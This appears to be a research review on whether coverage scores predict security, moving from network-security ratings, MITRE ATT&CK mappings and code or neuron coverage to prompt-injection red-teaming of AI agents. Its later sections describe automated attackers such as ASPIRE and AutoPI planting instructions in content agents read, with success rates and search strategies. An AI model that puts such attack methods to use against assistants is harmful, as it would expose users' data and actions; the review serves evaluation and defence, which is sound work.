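Large organizations have more machines, more staff and more money to steal, so size predicts incidents however good their security is. A rating that doesn't adjust for size may therefore mostly reflect how big a company is. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse on its network. Dozens of security indicators explained only another three percentage points, or about a tenth of the remaining variation. This somewhat understates the effect of security, because the study counted total abuse, and a host with ten times as many websites will have more bad ones even if it is equally careful. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also found that revenue was the most important predictor of claims.

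Unreported breaches can bias results in either direction. A company without monitoring may never discover that someone copied its files, and then it appears in the data as unbreached. This could partly explain why hospitals with more security technology had more recorded breaches. Using insurance claims data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the data cover only insured companies, and insurers sometimes resolve an incident without a formal claim.

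The review also warns that researchers study what is easy to measure. Ratings rely on what is visible from the internet, so researchers have many results about updates and exposed services but few about how staff respond to alerts. An outside scan could hardly have shown that the security team would ignore the alarms in the Target breach.

### Attackers who take any victim and attackers who want one

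An opportunistic attacker looks for anyone with a particular weakness. For example, they might scan the internet for an outdated login system and attack the systems they find. A targeted attacker wants something from one organization and keeps trying methods until one works.

Most of the measures that predicted incidents cover weaknesses an opportunistic attacker would look for. An outsider can find old software, missing updates and exposed services with a scanner. In one of the insurance studies, companies with exposed devices from Fortinet, which makes remote-access systems, were three times as likely to file a claim. Improving on these measures may protect a company partly because attackers move on to easier targets.

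None of these studies shows that a rating, a certificate or a count of controls predicts the success of targeted attackers. Most didn't record the kind of attacker. Liu and colleagues say that their method isn't meant to predict highly targeted, politically motivated attacks, and that their score is closer to the chance that an organization falls victim if someone targets it. Their method flagged Sony Pictures, which suffered such an attack in 2014, but it flags a tenth of all organizations, so this one case is weak evidence that it can predict such attacks.

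The clearest comparison of the two kinds of attacker comes from Google, which found that a login prompt on the user's own device stopped 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. Targeted attacks therefore got through four times as often (24% instead of 6%). A score based on the 94% would overstate the protection of someone who is targeted individually, such as a politician or a company's finance director.

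### Where the comparison with AI safeguards holds

A certificate and a safeguard checklist can both leave out the part of a system that an attacker uses. Target's certificate covered the card network but not the contractor's login, and a chatbot's safety score may not cover the emails that an agent reads. The outside ratings suggest that AI evaluators should look at maintenance, for example by measuring how many days a developer takes to fix a reported jailbreak or how many of its filters' alerts somebody reads. Developers might learn to improve these numbers without improving security, as with any published score.

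The distinction between opportunistic and targeted attackers also applies to AI assistants. An opportunist might send the same planted instruction to thousands of companies' assistants, and a decent filter may stop the attack at most of them. The buyer with the email assistant has more to fear from an attacker who wants one particular customer's file. The evidence from network security gives little reason to think that a score can predict how that attacker would fare.

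Company breaches are an imperfect comparison for AI jailbreaks because attackers choose their targets differently. Being slightly harder to break into than other companies can protect a small business, because attackers have millions of other targets. But there are only a few leading AI models, and a jailbreak for one may work for every customer who uses it, so attackers have good reason to keep trying even the strongest models, as they do with large companies like Sony or Target.

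A software update usually closes a known hole completely, so a company that installs it promptly is safe from that attack. But when an AI model is retrained to resist a reported attack, variations of the attack may still work. How quickly a developer fixes reported attacks may therefore predict a model's robustness less well than how quickly a company installed updates predicted breaches.

AI evaluators have fewer systems to compare and no long record of insurance claims, so they can't yet repeat most of these studies. But they can measure directly whether attacks succeed, which is a large advantage. With a developer's permission, a tester can attack the same AI system thousands of times, with each safeguard switched on and off, without anyone losing data. Researchers could not have run a similar experiment on 5,000 hospitals to see which security technologies mattered.

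## Did covering more attack techniques or more code predict better protection?

Code coverage, the share of a program that its tests run, predicts how many faults the tests catch, although researchers dispute how much of this comes from simply having more tests. Studies of attack-technique coverage examine the more basic question of whether scores are comparable across products and tests, and mostly find that they aren't. Both measures resemble the vendor's 95% more closely than a compliance audit does, because each is the share of items on a list that have been covered.

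### How security teams color in ATT&CK

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalog of what intruders have done in real computer networks. It has three main levels. A tactic is a goal, such as stealing passwords. A technique is a general way to reach that goal, and a procedure is exactly how one group carried out the technique, down to the command. The catalog is usually drawn as a matrix, with tactics as columns and techniques as cells. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques in the October version for company networks.

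Applebaum (2019), in MITRE's guide *Getting Started with ATT&CK*, explains how a security team can map its defenses onto the ATT&CK matrix. The team checks which techniques each of its detection rules would catch. A beginner marks each technique with one of three colors, depending on whether a rule will probably detect it, the team has no rule but collects the data one would need, or it has neither. A more experienced team grades its confidence in each detection as low, some or high. It maps each tool separately, then merges the maps, keeping the highest grade for each technique.

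The finished map shows control coverage, but the merging tends to overstate it. If a rule reliably catches one variant of a technique, the whole cell gets the best color, even if nothing catches the other variants. Applebaum warns about variants, tells teams not to expect precision, and recommends imitating attacks to check the map. In an example from Strom, Schulz and Nickels in the same guide, a team runs a harmless command that should set off an alert, but nothing happens because the computer wasn't sending its logs. The cell would still have been colored in because the rule existed.

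A team could also give 40% of the matrix at least the middle color by collecting just one kind of Windows log record. In the 2019 catalog, that record was enough in principle to detect 97 of 244 techniques.

### What commercial detection rules cover

Vendors of products that detect intruders on company computers often advertise their ATT&CK coverage. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined the detection rules of three such products as of October 2022, when ATT&CK listed 191 techniques. Carbon Black had rules for 55% of the techniques, Splunk for 52% and Elastic for 48%. Splunk had nearly twice as many rules as Elastic but covered only eight more techniques.

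Much of Splunk's and Elastic's coverage comes from rules that the vendors themselves mark as low or medium risk. Without those rules, coverage falls to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black publishes severity ratings instead of risk scores, and keeping only its high-severity rules lowers coverage much less, to 46%. Each technique also counts only once toward the percentage, although Carbon Black has 142 rules for one technique and many techniques have a single rule.

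For 53 of the techniques, none of the three products had a rule. Virkud and colleagues read the catalog's descriptions to find out why, and judged the suggested detection methods ineffective for 21 of them, often because they would cause too many false alarms. Other techniques happen in places the product doesn't monitor, such as when an attacker reads the victim's social media. A vendor could raise its score by writing rules for many of these techniques, but its customers would get more false alarms and little extra protection.

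The researchers also compared how products label the same threat. They found 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware, covered by rules in at least two products. The labels matched completely for only one of the 37, and for 19, no two products shared any technique label. Some disagreement is reasonable, since malware does many things and each product may look for a different one. But labels also differ when the behavior is the same. Elastic and Splunk each have a rule for suspicious uses of nslookup, a standard tool for looking up internet addresses, and the two rules differ by one search term. Elastic files its rule under controlling a hijacked computer, while Splunk files its rule under smuggling data out.

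Two products can therefore color different cells for the same detection. Even when they color the same cell, they may detect different things, because a technique includes many procedures and a product can claim it with one rule. Virkud and colleagues compared rules and labels but did not attack the products, so they could not determine which product catches more intruders. They did show that a buyer can't find this out by comparing coverage percentages. A company that assesses cyber risk told them that its customers often compare percentages anyway, and take 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

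### One technique, seen by every product and then by one in 30

MITRE also runs attacks to test detection products. In each round, its testers imitate one or two known hacking groups on a test network and record what each product detects at each step. The attacks follow a script, so these are static tests. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the four rounds from 2018 to 2022, in which 37 vendors took part.

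One technique in these tests is "Archive Collected Data", in which an intruder packs up files, usually before sending them out. Every product detected it in the 2020 round, but only one of 30 did in the 2022 round. Average visibility across techniques was about 80% in both rounds, so the products had not become worse in general. Shen and colleagues conclude that a technique is too coarse a unit for measuring coverage, because attackers can carry out the same one in completely different ways, which require different detection abilities. A vendor that marked this technique as covered after the 2020 round would have had good evidence for doing so, but would have been wrong about the 2022 attack.

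The size of the unit also affects what vendors can advertise. CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across the 20 steps of the 2020 test. Those steps consisted of 174 substeps, and its product recorded 152 of them (87%) and raised an alarm for 64 (37%).

Detecting an attack doesn't guarantee stopping it either. In separate tests in 2022, vendors could let their products block the attack. In one scenario, a Word document downloaded and ran a malicious program, and 19 of 22 products blocked it by the time it was obviously malicious. The other three could detect the connected steps in the detection test, but blocked the attack late or not at all. On Linux, only nine of 17 products stopped an attack that resembled those most of them had stopped on Windows. Shen and colleagues also note that MITRE published no counts of false alarms, so a product that flagged everything would appear to perform very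 well.

### An 88.3% that varies by stage

*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) collected 333 techniques used by 44 hacking groups, malware families and campaigns that had targeted healthcare. ATT&CK offers guidance on detecting 294 of them, or 88.3%. This figure measures the catalog's guidance, so it is the same even for a hospital that has never set up a detection rule.

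The researchers counted how many data sources, meaning kinds of log or record, the catalog lists for detecting each technique. The average number per technique varies widely between the stages of an attack. The table shows some of these averages beside the share of techniques at each stage for which Virkud and colleagues found commercial rules. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of the catalog.

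| Stage | Data sources per technique | Rule in at least one of three products | Rule in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the victim) | 0.67 | 40% | 0% |
| Resource development (getting tools and servers) | 1.59 | 29% | 0% |
| Command and control | 2.28 | 69% | 19% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining more access) | 4.00 | 92% | 85% |
| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | 4.50 | 56% | 22% |
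| Exfiltration (taking data out) | 5.00 | 44% | 11% |

An average over all stages would hide the results at both ends of this table. The first two stages have little coverage by any measure, probably because they mostly happen outside the victim's network. Exfiltration has the most data sources but relatively few rules, so products don't necessarily follow good guidance. A hospital worried about stolen patient records would want to know about the exfiltration row.

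Rahi and colleagues go further and argue that guidance is thinnest where attackers put in the most effort. Their data support this only weakly. They found that defense evasion was the most common tactic in every year, but it averages 3.69 data sources, which is in the middle of the range. A count of data sources is also a crude measure, since one good source may be worth more than five noisy ones. MITRE has since stopped using data sources, according to its *Updates* (2025).

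Changes to the catalog can change a coverage score even when the defenses stay the same. Carbon Black's 105 techniques were 55% of the 191 in the catalog in 2022, but would be 46% of today's 227. MITRE also split defense evasion into two tactics in April 2026 (*Updates*, 2026), so scores by tactic have a new denominator too.

Companies can also count how many attack techniques their security controls address. Rahman and Williams (2022), in *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, used an existing mapping between 298 controls from an American government standard and 188 ATT&CK techniques. No control addresses 53 of the techniques. Twenty of the controls address 134 of the remaining 135, so by this count, a company with those 20 would gain only one technique by adding the other 278. The extra controls might still be valuable, as a second line of defense or because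 they do the same job better. The count can't show this because the mapping records only that a control helps against a technique, not whether it is sufficient.

### Code coverage and the number of tests

Software developers have been checking coverage against results for longer. A test suite is a set of small tests that run parts of a program and check the output. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the suite runs. To see how good a suite is, researchers plant faults in copies of the program, for example by changing "equal to" into "greater than or equal to", and count how many copies fail a test.

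Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined the link between coverage and effectiveness in five large Java programs. They suspected that earlier studies had mistaken the effect of suite size for the effect of coverage, because adding tests usually raises both coverage and the number of faults found. To compare suites of the same size, they drew random tests from each program's own suite to make 1,000 suites of three tests, 1,000 of ten, 1,000 of 30 and so on, for a total of 31,000.

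Coverage had a moderate to high correlation with the share of faults found across test suites of all sizes, but typically only a low to moderate correlation among suites of the same size. Stricter kinds of coverage, which require tests to try more combinations of conditions, were no better at predicting the share of faults found. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021), a blog post about the study, concludes that most of the predictive value comes from the number of tests.

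Coverage can help forecast how good a program's tests are, even if it does so only because larger test suites tend to cover more code. A program whose tests cover 90% of the code will probably have better tests than one at 30%. Why coverage predicts test quality matters a great deal to a manager who sets a target of 90%, because developers can reach the target with tests that run a lot of code and check very little. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore recommend using coverage to find undertested parts of a program, but advise against using it as a target.

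The researchers also left out any planted fault that a program's full test suite missed. Checking tens of thousands of cases by hand wasn't practical, so they assumed these changes were harmless. The correlations therefore describe only faults that some existing test could catch.

Gopinath and colleagues disagreed at the same conference, in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They compared about 200 programs, each with its own suite, instead of many suites for one program. Statement coverage was the best predictor of how well a suite detected planted faults, and adding suite size didn't improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes reply that size might add nothing because coverage already reflects it. The studies also apply to different situations. Gopinath's setup is closer to that of a buyer comparing finished products than to that of a developer choosing between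 test suites for one program.

In 2020, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, reexamined the role of suite size. According to a later summary, they found that grouping suites by size was a serious threat to the 2014 result, and their own experiments showed a very strong correlation between coverage and faults found. In general, grouping by size can hide a correlation because random suites of equal size tend to have similar coverage, and a correlation can look weak within a narrow range even when it is strong over the full range. For example, height does little to predict scoring among basketball players who are all about two meters tall.

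### Do the tools that reach the most code find the most bugs?

A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of inputs to make it crash. When no fuzzer finds a bug, developers often choose between fuzzers by comparing how much code each one reaches.

*On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) found a very strong correlation between the amount of code a fuzzer covered and the number of bugs it found. The researchers ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, 20 times each, for 23 hours at a time, using real bugs instead of planted ones. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports, and removing duplicates left 235 separate bugs.

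But the ranking of the ten fuzzers by coverage agreed only moderately with their ranking by bugs found, with a rank correlation of 0.38 after one hour and 0.49 after 23 hours. When two fuzzers differed clearly on both measures, the one with more coverage still found fewer bugs on 10% to 15% of the programs. Coverage can correlate strongly with bugs found and still rank fuzzers poorly. All ten fuzzers reach more code and find more bugs as they run, so the two measures rise together, but the differences between good fuzzers at any one moment are small and may depend on other things. The same problem arose with AI models, where static benchmarks separated weak models from strong ones but were poor at ordering the strong ones.

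Some of the disagreement may come from the small number of bugs. With about ten per program, a fuzzer can move up or down a place in the ranking by luck. The time limit also matters, since results after one hour did not strongly agree with results after 23 hours, even on the same measure.

Böhme and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wei and colleagues in which coverage reached 90% in the first third of a run and rose only to 94% by the end. More than half of the bugs turned up in the last two thirds, so high coverage did not mean that most of the bugs had been found.

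### Neuron coverage

Code coverage is of little use for testing a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code and only the numbers differ. *DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron, one of the network's small computing units, counts as covered if at least one test input pushes its output above a chosen threshold. The researchers searched for inputs that both activated new neurons and made similar networks give different outputs. They found thousands of errors, including some in networks for self-driving cars. Because the search looked for differing outputs as well as coverage, its success doesn't show that coverage alone measures anything important.

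In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong and colleagues compared measures of coverage with measures of robustness on 100 networks. The correlation was limited, and raising coverage did not help make the networks more robust. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) modified standard attack programs to produce inputs that activated more neurons. The inputs with higher coverage exposed fewer defects and looked less natural.

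Each statement in a program has a definite function, so a test that never runs the statement leaves that function unchecked. A single neuron usually has no such function, and a network's errors depend on how many neurons act together. Activating each neuron once covers very few of those combinations. Dong and colleagues' study is the only one here that checks a coverage measure against robustness to attack, and its networks are much smaller than today's language models.

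### Why low coverage is more informative

A test can't find a fault in code that it never runs. If *c* is the share of faults that lie in covered code, and *q* is the share of those that the tests catch, then

share of all faults caught = c × q

Since *q* can be anything from 0 to 1, coverage limits the share of faults that tests can catch but doesn't guarantee that they catch any. If faults are spread evenly, tests that cover 30% of the code catch between 0% and 30% of the faults, and tests that cover 95% catch between 0% and 95%. Coverage of 30% is therefore enough to conclude that the tests miss most faults, but coverage of 95% reveals little about how many they catch.

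Suppose a program divides a bill by the number of customers, and its only test uses five customers. The test runs the line that does the division, so that line counts as covered, but the program still fails when there are no customers. Similarly, an ATT&CK cell with one rule for one variant, or a category on the vendor's scorecard with one weak filter, counts as covered but can still miss attacks.

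The limit applies only if the list matches what can go wrong. A detection product with no rules for reconnaissance may have had no way to detect it, so its low score is weak evidence about its quality. The formula also assumes that faults stay where they are, as software bugs do, but attackers look for techniques that nobody covers. None of these studies tested an attacker who adapts.

Partial coverage is in one way more useful in network security than on an AI scorecard, because a network intruder usually has to complete a series of steps and the defender may need to notice only one. If rules catch half of all techniques and an intruder uses ten at random, the chance of catching at least one is 99.9%. Real intruders don't choose at random, but the tests that Shen and colleagues analyzed suggest that having several steps to detect does help the defender. When MITRE cut one long attack into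 four separate pieces, three of the pieces each got past between 27% and 45% of the products, while each of two fuller attacks got past 5%.

The vendor's 20 categories are alternative ways to attack the assistant, so an attacker needs only one that the safeguards miss.

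## How can coverage be measured so that it says something about robustness?

A coverage score is informative about robustness only if an adaptive attacker has tried every category on the list and the report separates categories where the attacks failed from categories nobody tried. Few published scores meet both conditions. Adaptive testing isn't enough on its own, because a weak system can look strong if the attacker searches too narrowly.

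### Adaptive tests that search too narrowly

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) compared four automated attackers on an AI agent built on Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Three of them succeeded in at most 0.7% of their tests, even though they could revise their attacks. A developer who used only those three might have called the agent robust. The fourth, the researchers' own attacker, also called ASPIRE, succeeded in 52.4% of its tests in one set of environments and 37.8% in another.

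The three weaker attackers could change only the planted text, while the user requests stayed fixed. ASPIRE starts from a description of the agent's tools. It chooses which harm to aim for and where to plant the text, writes the user's harmless request, and updates a map of the agent's behavior after each round. A run has eight rounds of up to 16 tests each. The comparison favors ASPIRE, because an attacker who also writes the user's request can pick situations where the agent is easiest to mislead. A stranger who emails the buyer's assistant can't decide what an employee will ask it next. Still, employees make many kinds of requests, and a test with one fixed request per scenario leaves most of them out.

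ASPIRE's results also show that a higher success rate can come with lower coverage. He and colleagues count each distinct combination of harm, attack method and place of entry as one vulnerability. A version of ASPIRE that only refined its initial ideas succeeded in 45.5% of tests and found 24 vulnerabilities, while a version that only looked for new ideas succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. The complete system succeeded in 52.4% of tests and found 96. A developer who chose between the two partial versions by success rate would have found less than a third as many vulnerabilities as the other version found.

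The paper's introduction reports coverage of 98.4% of tools, but that figure counts only tools that *read* outside content (60 of 61). ASPIRE misused 52 (58%) of the 90 tools that *act*, such as those that send messages or move money. The other 38 may be secure, or ASPIRE may have needed more than eight rounds to misuse them.

### A wide search and a successful one

Damianakis and Psounis designed AutoPI to find many ways of breaking a target. In its full sweep, an attacking model writes one attack for each of the 132 sub-techniques in the taxonomy, then revises each failed attack up to three times using feedback from a judging model. Including one fixed opening attempt, that is at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario. A shorter version stops after the first attack for each sub-technique. A third version doesn't use the taxonomy and instead revises the opening attempt up to 600 times.

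The table compares these versions with two attackers that were trained beforehand. CtH was trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust models, and PIMiner built a library of strategies. The target is Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, on about 949 AgentDojo scenarios. Including training, no attacker used more computing power than the full sweep.

| Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques with a success (of 34) |
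|---|---|---|---|
| CtH | 41 | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, reworking one attack | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, first pass only | 133 | 24.4% | 26 |

The widest search broke about half as many scenarios as CtH. Across the five attackers, the table gives a rank correlation of −0.8 between scenarios broken and techniques covered. This figure is only illustrative, because three of the five attackers are versions of one tool, two of those share a run, and the technique counts for CtH and PIMiner come from longer runs of 100 attempts. With five attackers, a correlation this far from zero would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The correlation is close to zero if the fixed opening attempt, which broke 10.4% of scenarios and covered five techniques, is counted as a sixth attacker. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the correlation for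 the five attackers is +0.29, but each broke only five or six of 97 scenarios.

The correlation also compares attackers, but a buyer needs to compare defenses. Both columns help with that, because CtH better estimates how often Qwen breaks and the full sweep finds more things to fix. More than 99% of CtH's successes share one technique, so a developer who trained a model only on those successes would learn little about most of the other techniques.

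Technique coverage can be high even when a system rarely breaks. Against Haiku 5.5, the full sweep succeeded with techniques from five of the six classes but broke only six scenarios. One attack can combine several techniques, so a few successes can fill many cells.

AutoPI's lead in coverage is smaller than it appears in the table. AutoPI writes its attacks from the same taxonomy used to measure their variety, and an attacker with more successes tends to cover more techniques. In samples of 98 successes per attacker, AutoPI's full sweep averaged 22.9 techniques and PIMiner averaged 20.4. On a measure of variety that doesn't use the taxonomy, the two scored about the same or PIMiner led, depending on which software compared the texts.

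Evaluators should measure test coverage by labeling the attacks that actually ran, because counting the planned attacks would overstate it. In the experiments, only 73% of the sweep's successful attacks showed the sub-technique that AutoPI had specified. On a second benchmark, the attacking model declined some of the goals and produced nothing usable in 24% of the sweep's attempts.

### Does broader training make a model harder to break?

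If training on a wider range of attacks helps a model resist unfamiliar ones, the breadth of its training is a form of coverage that directly affects robustness. The fixed-size jailbreak experiment by Dabas and colleagues supports the idea that wider training helps. The evidence for prompt injection is more mixed than the figure usually quoted from it suggests. That figure is a rise in one attack's success rate from 25.7% to 30.7% after narrow training.

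That figure comes from a pilot experiment by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from ASPIRE's, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on fixed attacks plus automatically generated ones, and the generated attacks turned out to cluster on two templates. The attack success rate rose for one unseen family by 21 cases out of 420, which could be chance, but the average over all five families held back for testing fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. An adaptive search that had broken 57.5% of a set of vulnerable scenarios now broke 40.0%.

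So narrow training made this model safer overall. But two of the five families were the templates that the generated attacks had clustered around, which probably explains part of the lower average. The model also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 49.5% instead of 61.9%.

The researchers then built RETA, a training method that rewards the attacking model for strategies that its earlier successes don't explain. The table shows how Qwen3-4B performed after different kinds of training.

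| Training | ASR, held-back fixed attacks | ASR, adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Fixed attacks only | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| Varied generated attacks | 4.2% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
| Full RETA method | 2.9% | 7.5% | 60.8% |

Variety may not explain all of the large improvement from the second row to the third, because the varied attacks also came from an attacker that learned from its successes, while the fixed ones did not. In a narrower comparison, two runs differed only in whether the attacker was rewarded for variety. Each run had five phases of attack generation, and each phase's attacks were used to train a fresh model. With the reward, an unseen attack's success rate fell from 50% after the first phase to 20% after the last, while without it the rate rose from 20% to 25%. The direction of these changes supports variety,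 but the runs started 30 points apart and ended only five points apart.

RETA's headline result is an average across attacks, so it understates how often an attacker who can try several of them would succeed. Six adaptive attacks on 40 scenarios succeeded seven times in 240 attempts, an average of 2.92%. The best single attack broke three scenarios. An attacker who tried all six would therefore have broken between three and seven of the 40 scenarios, or 7.5% to 17.5%, depending on how much the successes overlapped.

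### What a failed attack proves

One reproduced success proves that a system can be broken, however little else the test covered. A pass supports only a limited claim, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the limit. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

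For 520 attempts, *p* is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The left side of the formula is also the chance that another *n* attempts will all fail. A tester who makes 200 attempts without success therefore can't rule out a 95% chance that an attacker will succeed within another 200. To rule out a chance above 10%, the tester needs about 5,700 attempts without a success, or 28 times as many as the attacker makes.

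This asymmetry between passes and failures doesn't hold for every question. Kaur also asks how far a result should shift someone's belief between two hypotheses, that a system gives harmful answers at rate *p* or at half that rate. A clean result on *n* prompts multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

With 520 prompts and a *p* of 0.1%, that factor is 0.77, so a clean result is hardly any evidence, while a single harmful answer multiplies the odds by 1.54. With a *p* of 1%, a clean result cuts the odds to about a fourteenth, and Kaur concludes that it outweighs a single failure. At that rate, though, a single failure also favors the *safer* hypothesis, since the worse system should have failed about five times. Clean results are therefore useful evidence about common failures, but the calculation doesn't help a buyer who can't tolerate even one stolen file.

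Adaptive tests provide fewer independent trials than they seem to. If an expert makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, Kaur counts them as one trial. Ruling out a success rate above 10% for such campaigns would take 29 of them, all unsuccessful and each starting from scratch, and few evaluations run close to that many.

A failed campaign is informative only if the same attacker would probably have broken a weaker system. Suppose an attacker breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. One failure then multiplies the odds that the target is strong by nine. If the attacker breaks 90% of weak systems and 85% of strong ones, the factor is only 1.5. Kaur therefore recommends testing the attacker on a system known to be vulnerable. That check is necessary but may not be enough. VeriGrey, one of the attackers that failed against Gemini 3.7 Flash in the ASPIRE experiments, succeeded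 67.8% of the time against the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, by its own measure. It would have passed the check and still missed what ASPIRE found.

Varied prompts also provide more statistical information. Prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so each adds less information than an independent prompt would. For groups of *m* prompts whose results have a correlation of *ρ*, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. Spreading the same number of prompts over more techniques would recover some of that loss.

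### What a useful report would contain

The vendor's 98% is an average over only six of 20 categories. The other 14 are untested and could have any pass rate from zero to 100%, so the average over all 20 could be anywhere from 29% to 99%. Readers can see this uncertainty if a report marks untested categories as unknown. ASPIRE's map of an agent labels attacks as confirmed, partial, failed or untested, and He, Mitra and colleagues don't treat a failed attack as proof of security.

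The next table is an invented report on the buyer's assistant. The same adaptive attacker tried 40 scenarios in each tested category.

| Where the attack enters | Broken after 1 attempt | After 20 | After 200 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of an email | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 14 of 40 | Weak against a persistent outsider |
| Customer chat | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 2 of 40 | Some successes |
| Email attachment | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | Up to 7% of such scenarios may still break |
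| Calendar invitation | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown |

The average pass rate on first attempts would be 100%. After 200 attempts, the attacker has broken an average of 13% of scenarios across the tested categories and 35% in the worst one. The buyer needs the worst-category figure and the name of that category, because the worst category for one company may not matter to another. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports results for an agent safeguard this way. After attackers had adapted to the safeguard, they still succeeded 43.3% of the time in the hardest of six risk families, compared with 8.3% in the family for privacy and data flow, so the worst figure alone would have misled someone worried about stolen files.

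Evaluators who report a 0% attack success rate should also report the conditions it depends on. *The Same Zero* (2026) discusses a safeguard that approves an agent's actions by checking stored records of where information came from and what a user confirmed. No attacks succeeded while those records were intact, but 8.8% succeeded when an attacker could forge 10% of the confirmations. Another safeguard might reach 0% without relying on such records, and a table of success rates alone would not show the difference.

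The report should also give the date of its taxonomy. Lists of attack techniques grow, as ATT&CK has, so without a date readers can't tell what a coverage figure leaves out.

Kaur's reporting template includes the exact number of failures and trials, what counted as one trial, and how well the attacker did against a system known to be weak. Developers already have much of this information, but in nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

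### The missing study

None of this shows whether a coverage score predicts robustness. The closest data come from the training study by He, Wang and colleagues, who tested seven existing defenses on two small models. They averaged each defense's results over five families of fixed attacks, an average that is a little like a coverage score, and separately over the six adaptive attacks. The rank correlation between the two averages, calculated from their results, is 0.11 on one model and −0.07 on the other.

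PIGuard accounts for much of the disagreement between the fixed and adaptive results. It did best of the seven defenses against the fixed attacks on both models and worst against the adaptive ones, where it did worse than no defense. In the AgentDojo runs by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard instead produced most of the agreement, because it did well on both measures. With seven defenses, a single unusual one can determine whether the two measures appear to agree.

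A proper validation study would start with more systems, chosen to include some with poor scores. With eight systems, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, and the study would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about one time in five. With 30 systems, the threshold falls to about 0.36, and the chance of detecting the same correlation rises to about four in five. The systems should come from many developers, since models from one family aren't fully independent.

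Before any attack, the researchers would calculate and publish every system's control coverage, test coverage and average pass rate, using a dated taxonomy. They would also record simpler predictors, such as the developer's name and the result of one inexpensive attack. Coverage is worth measuring only if it predicts robustness better when added to these simpler predictors than they do alone.

The attackers would then work without knowing the scores or, as far as possible, which system they faced. Each system would face several separate campaigns, in random order because attackers improve with practice. Budgets should be equal in computing as well as in attempts, since Damianakis and Psounis estimate that one attempt by PIMiner takes about 24 times as much computing as one by AutoPI. At least some attackers should choose their methods without the taxonomy behind the scores, because otherwise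 the attacks and the scores would both be based on it. Wherever possible, a program should check whether each attack achieved its goal, so that a judging model's errors don't favor some systems.

The researchers should also say in advance which results would count for and against each claim. A correlation of 0.7 would support using the score to rank systems, but it wouldn't justify a pass mark of 95% if attackers still broke most systems above the mark. The study should therefore separately report the share of systems above the mark that attackers broke. A correlation near zero over 30 systems would be strong evidence that buyers should ignore the score.

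Such a study is affordable, at least with automated attackers. Testing 30 systems on 40 scenarios each, with up to 200 attempts per scenario, would require at most 240,000 attempts per attacker. AutoPI's full sweep of Qwen made about 305,000 attempts in 96 GPU hours. Commercial models would add usage fees. Skilled human attackers would cost far more, so researchers might use them only on a random subset of the systems, to check whether the automated attackers had ranked those systems correctly.
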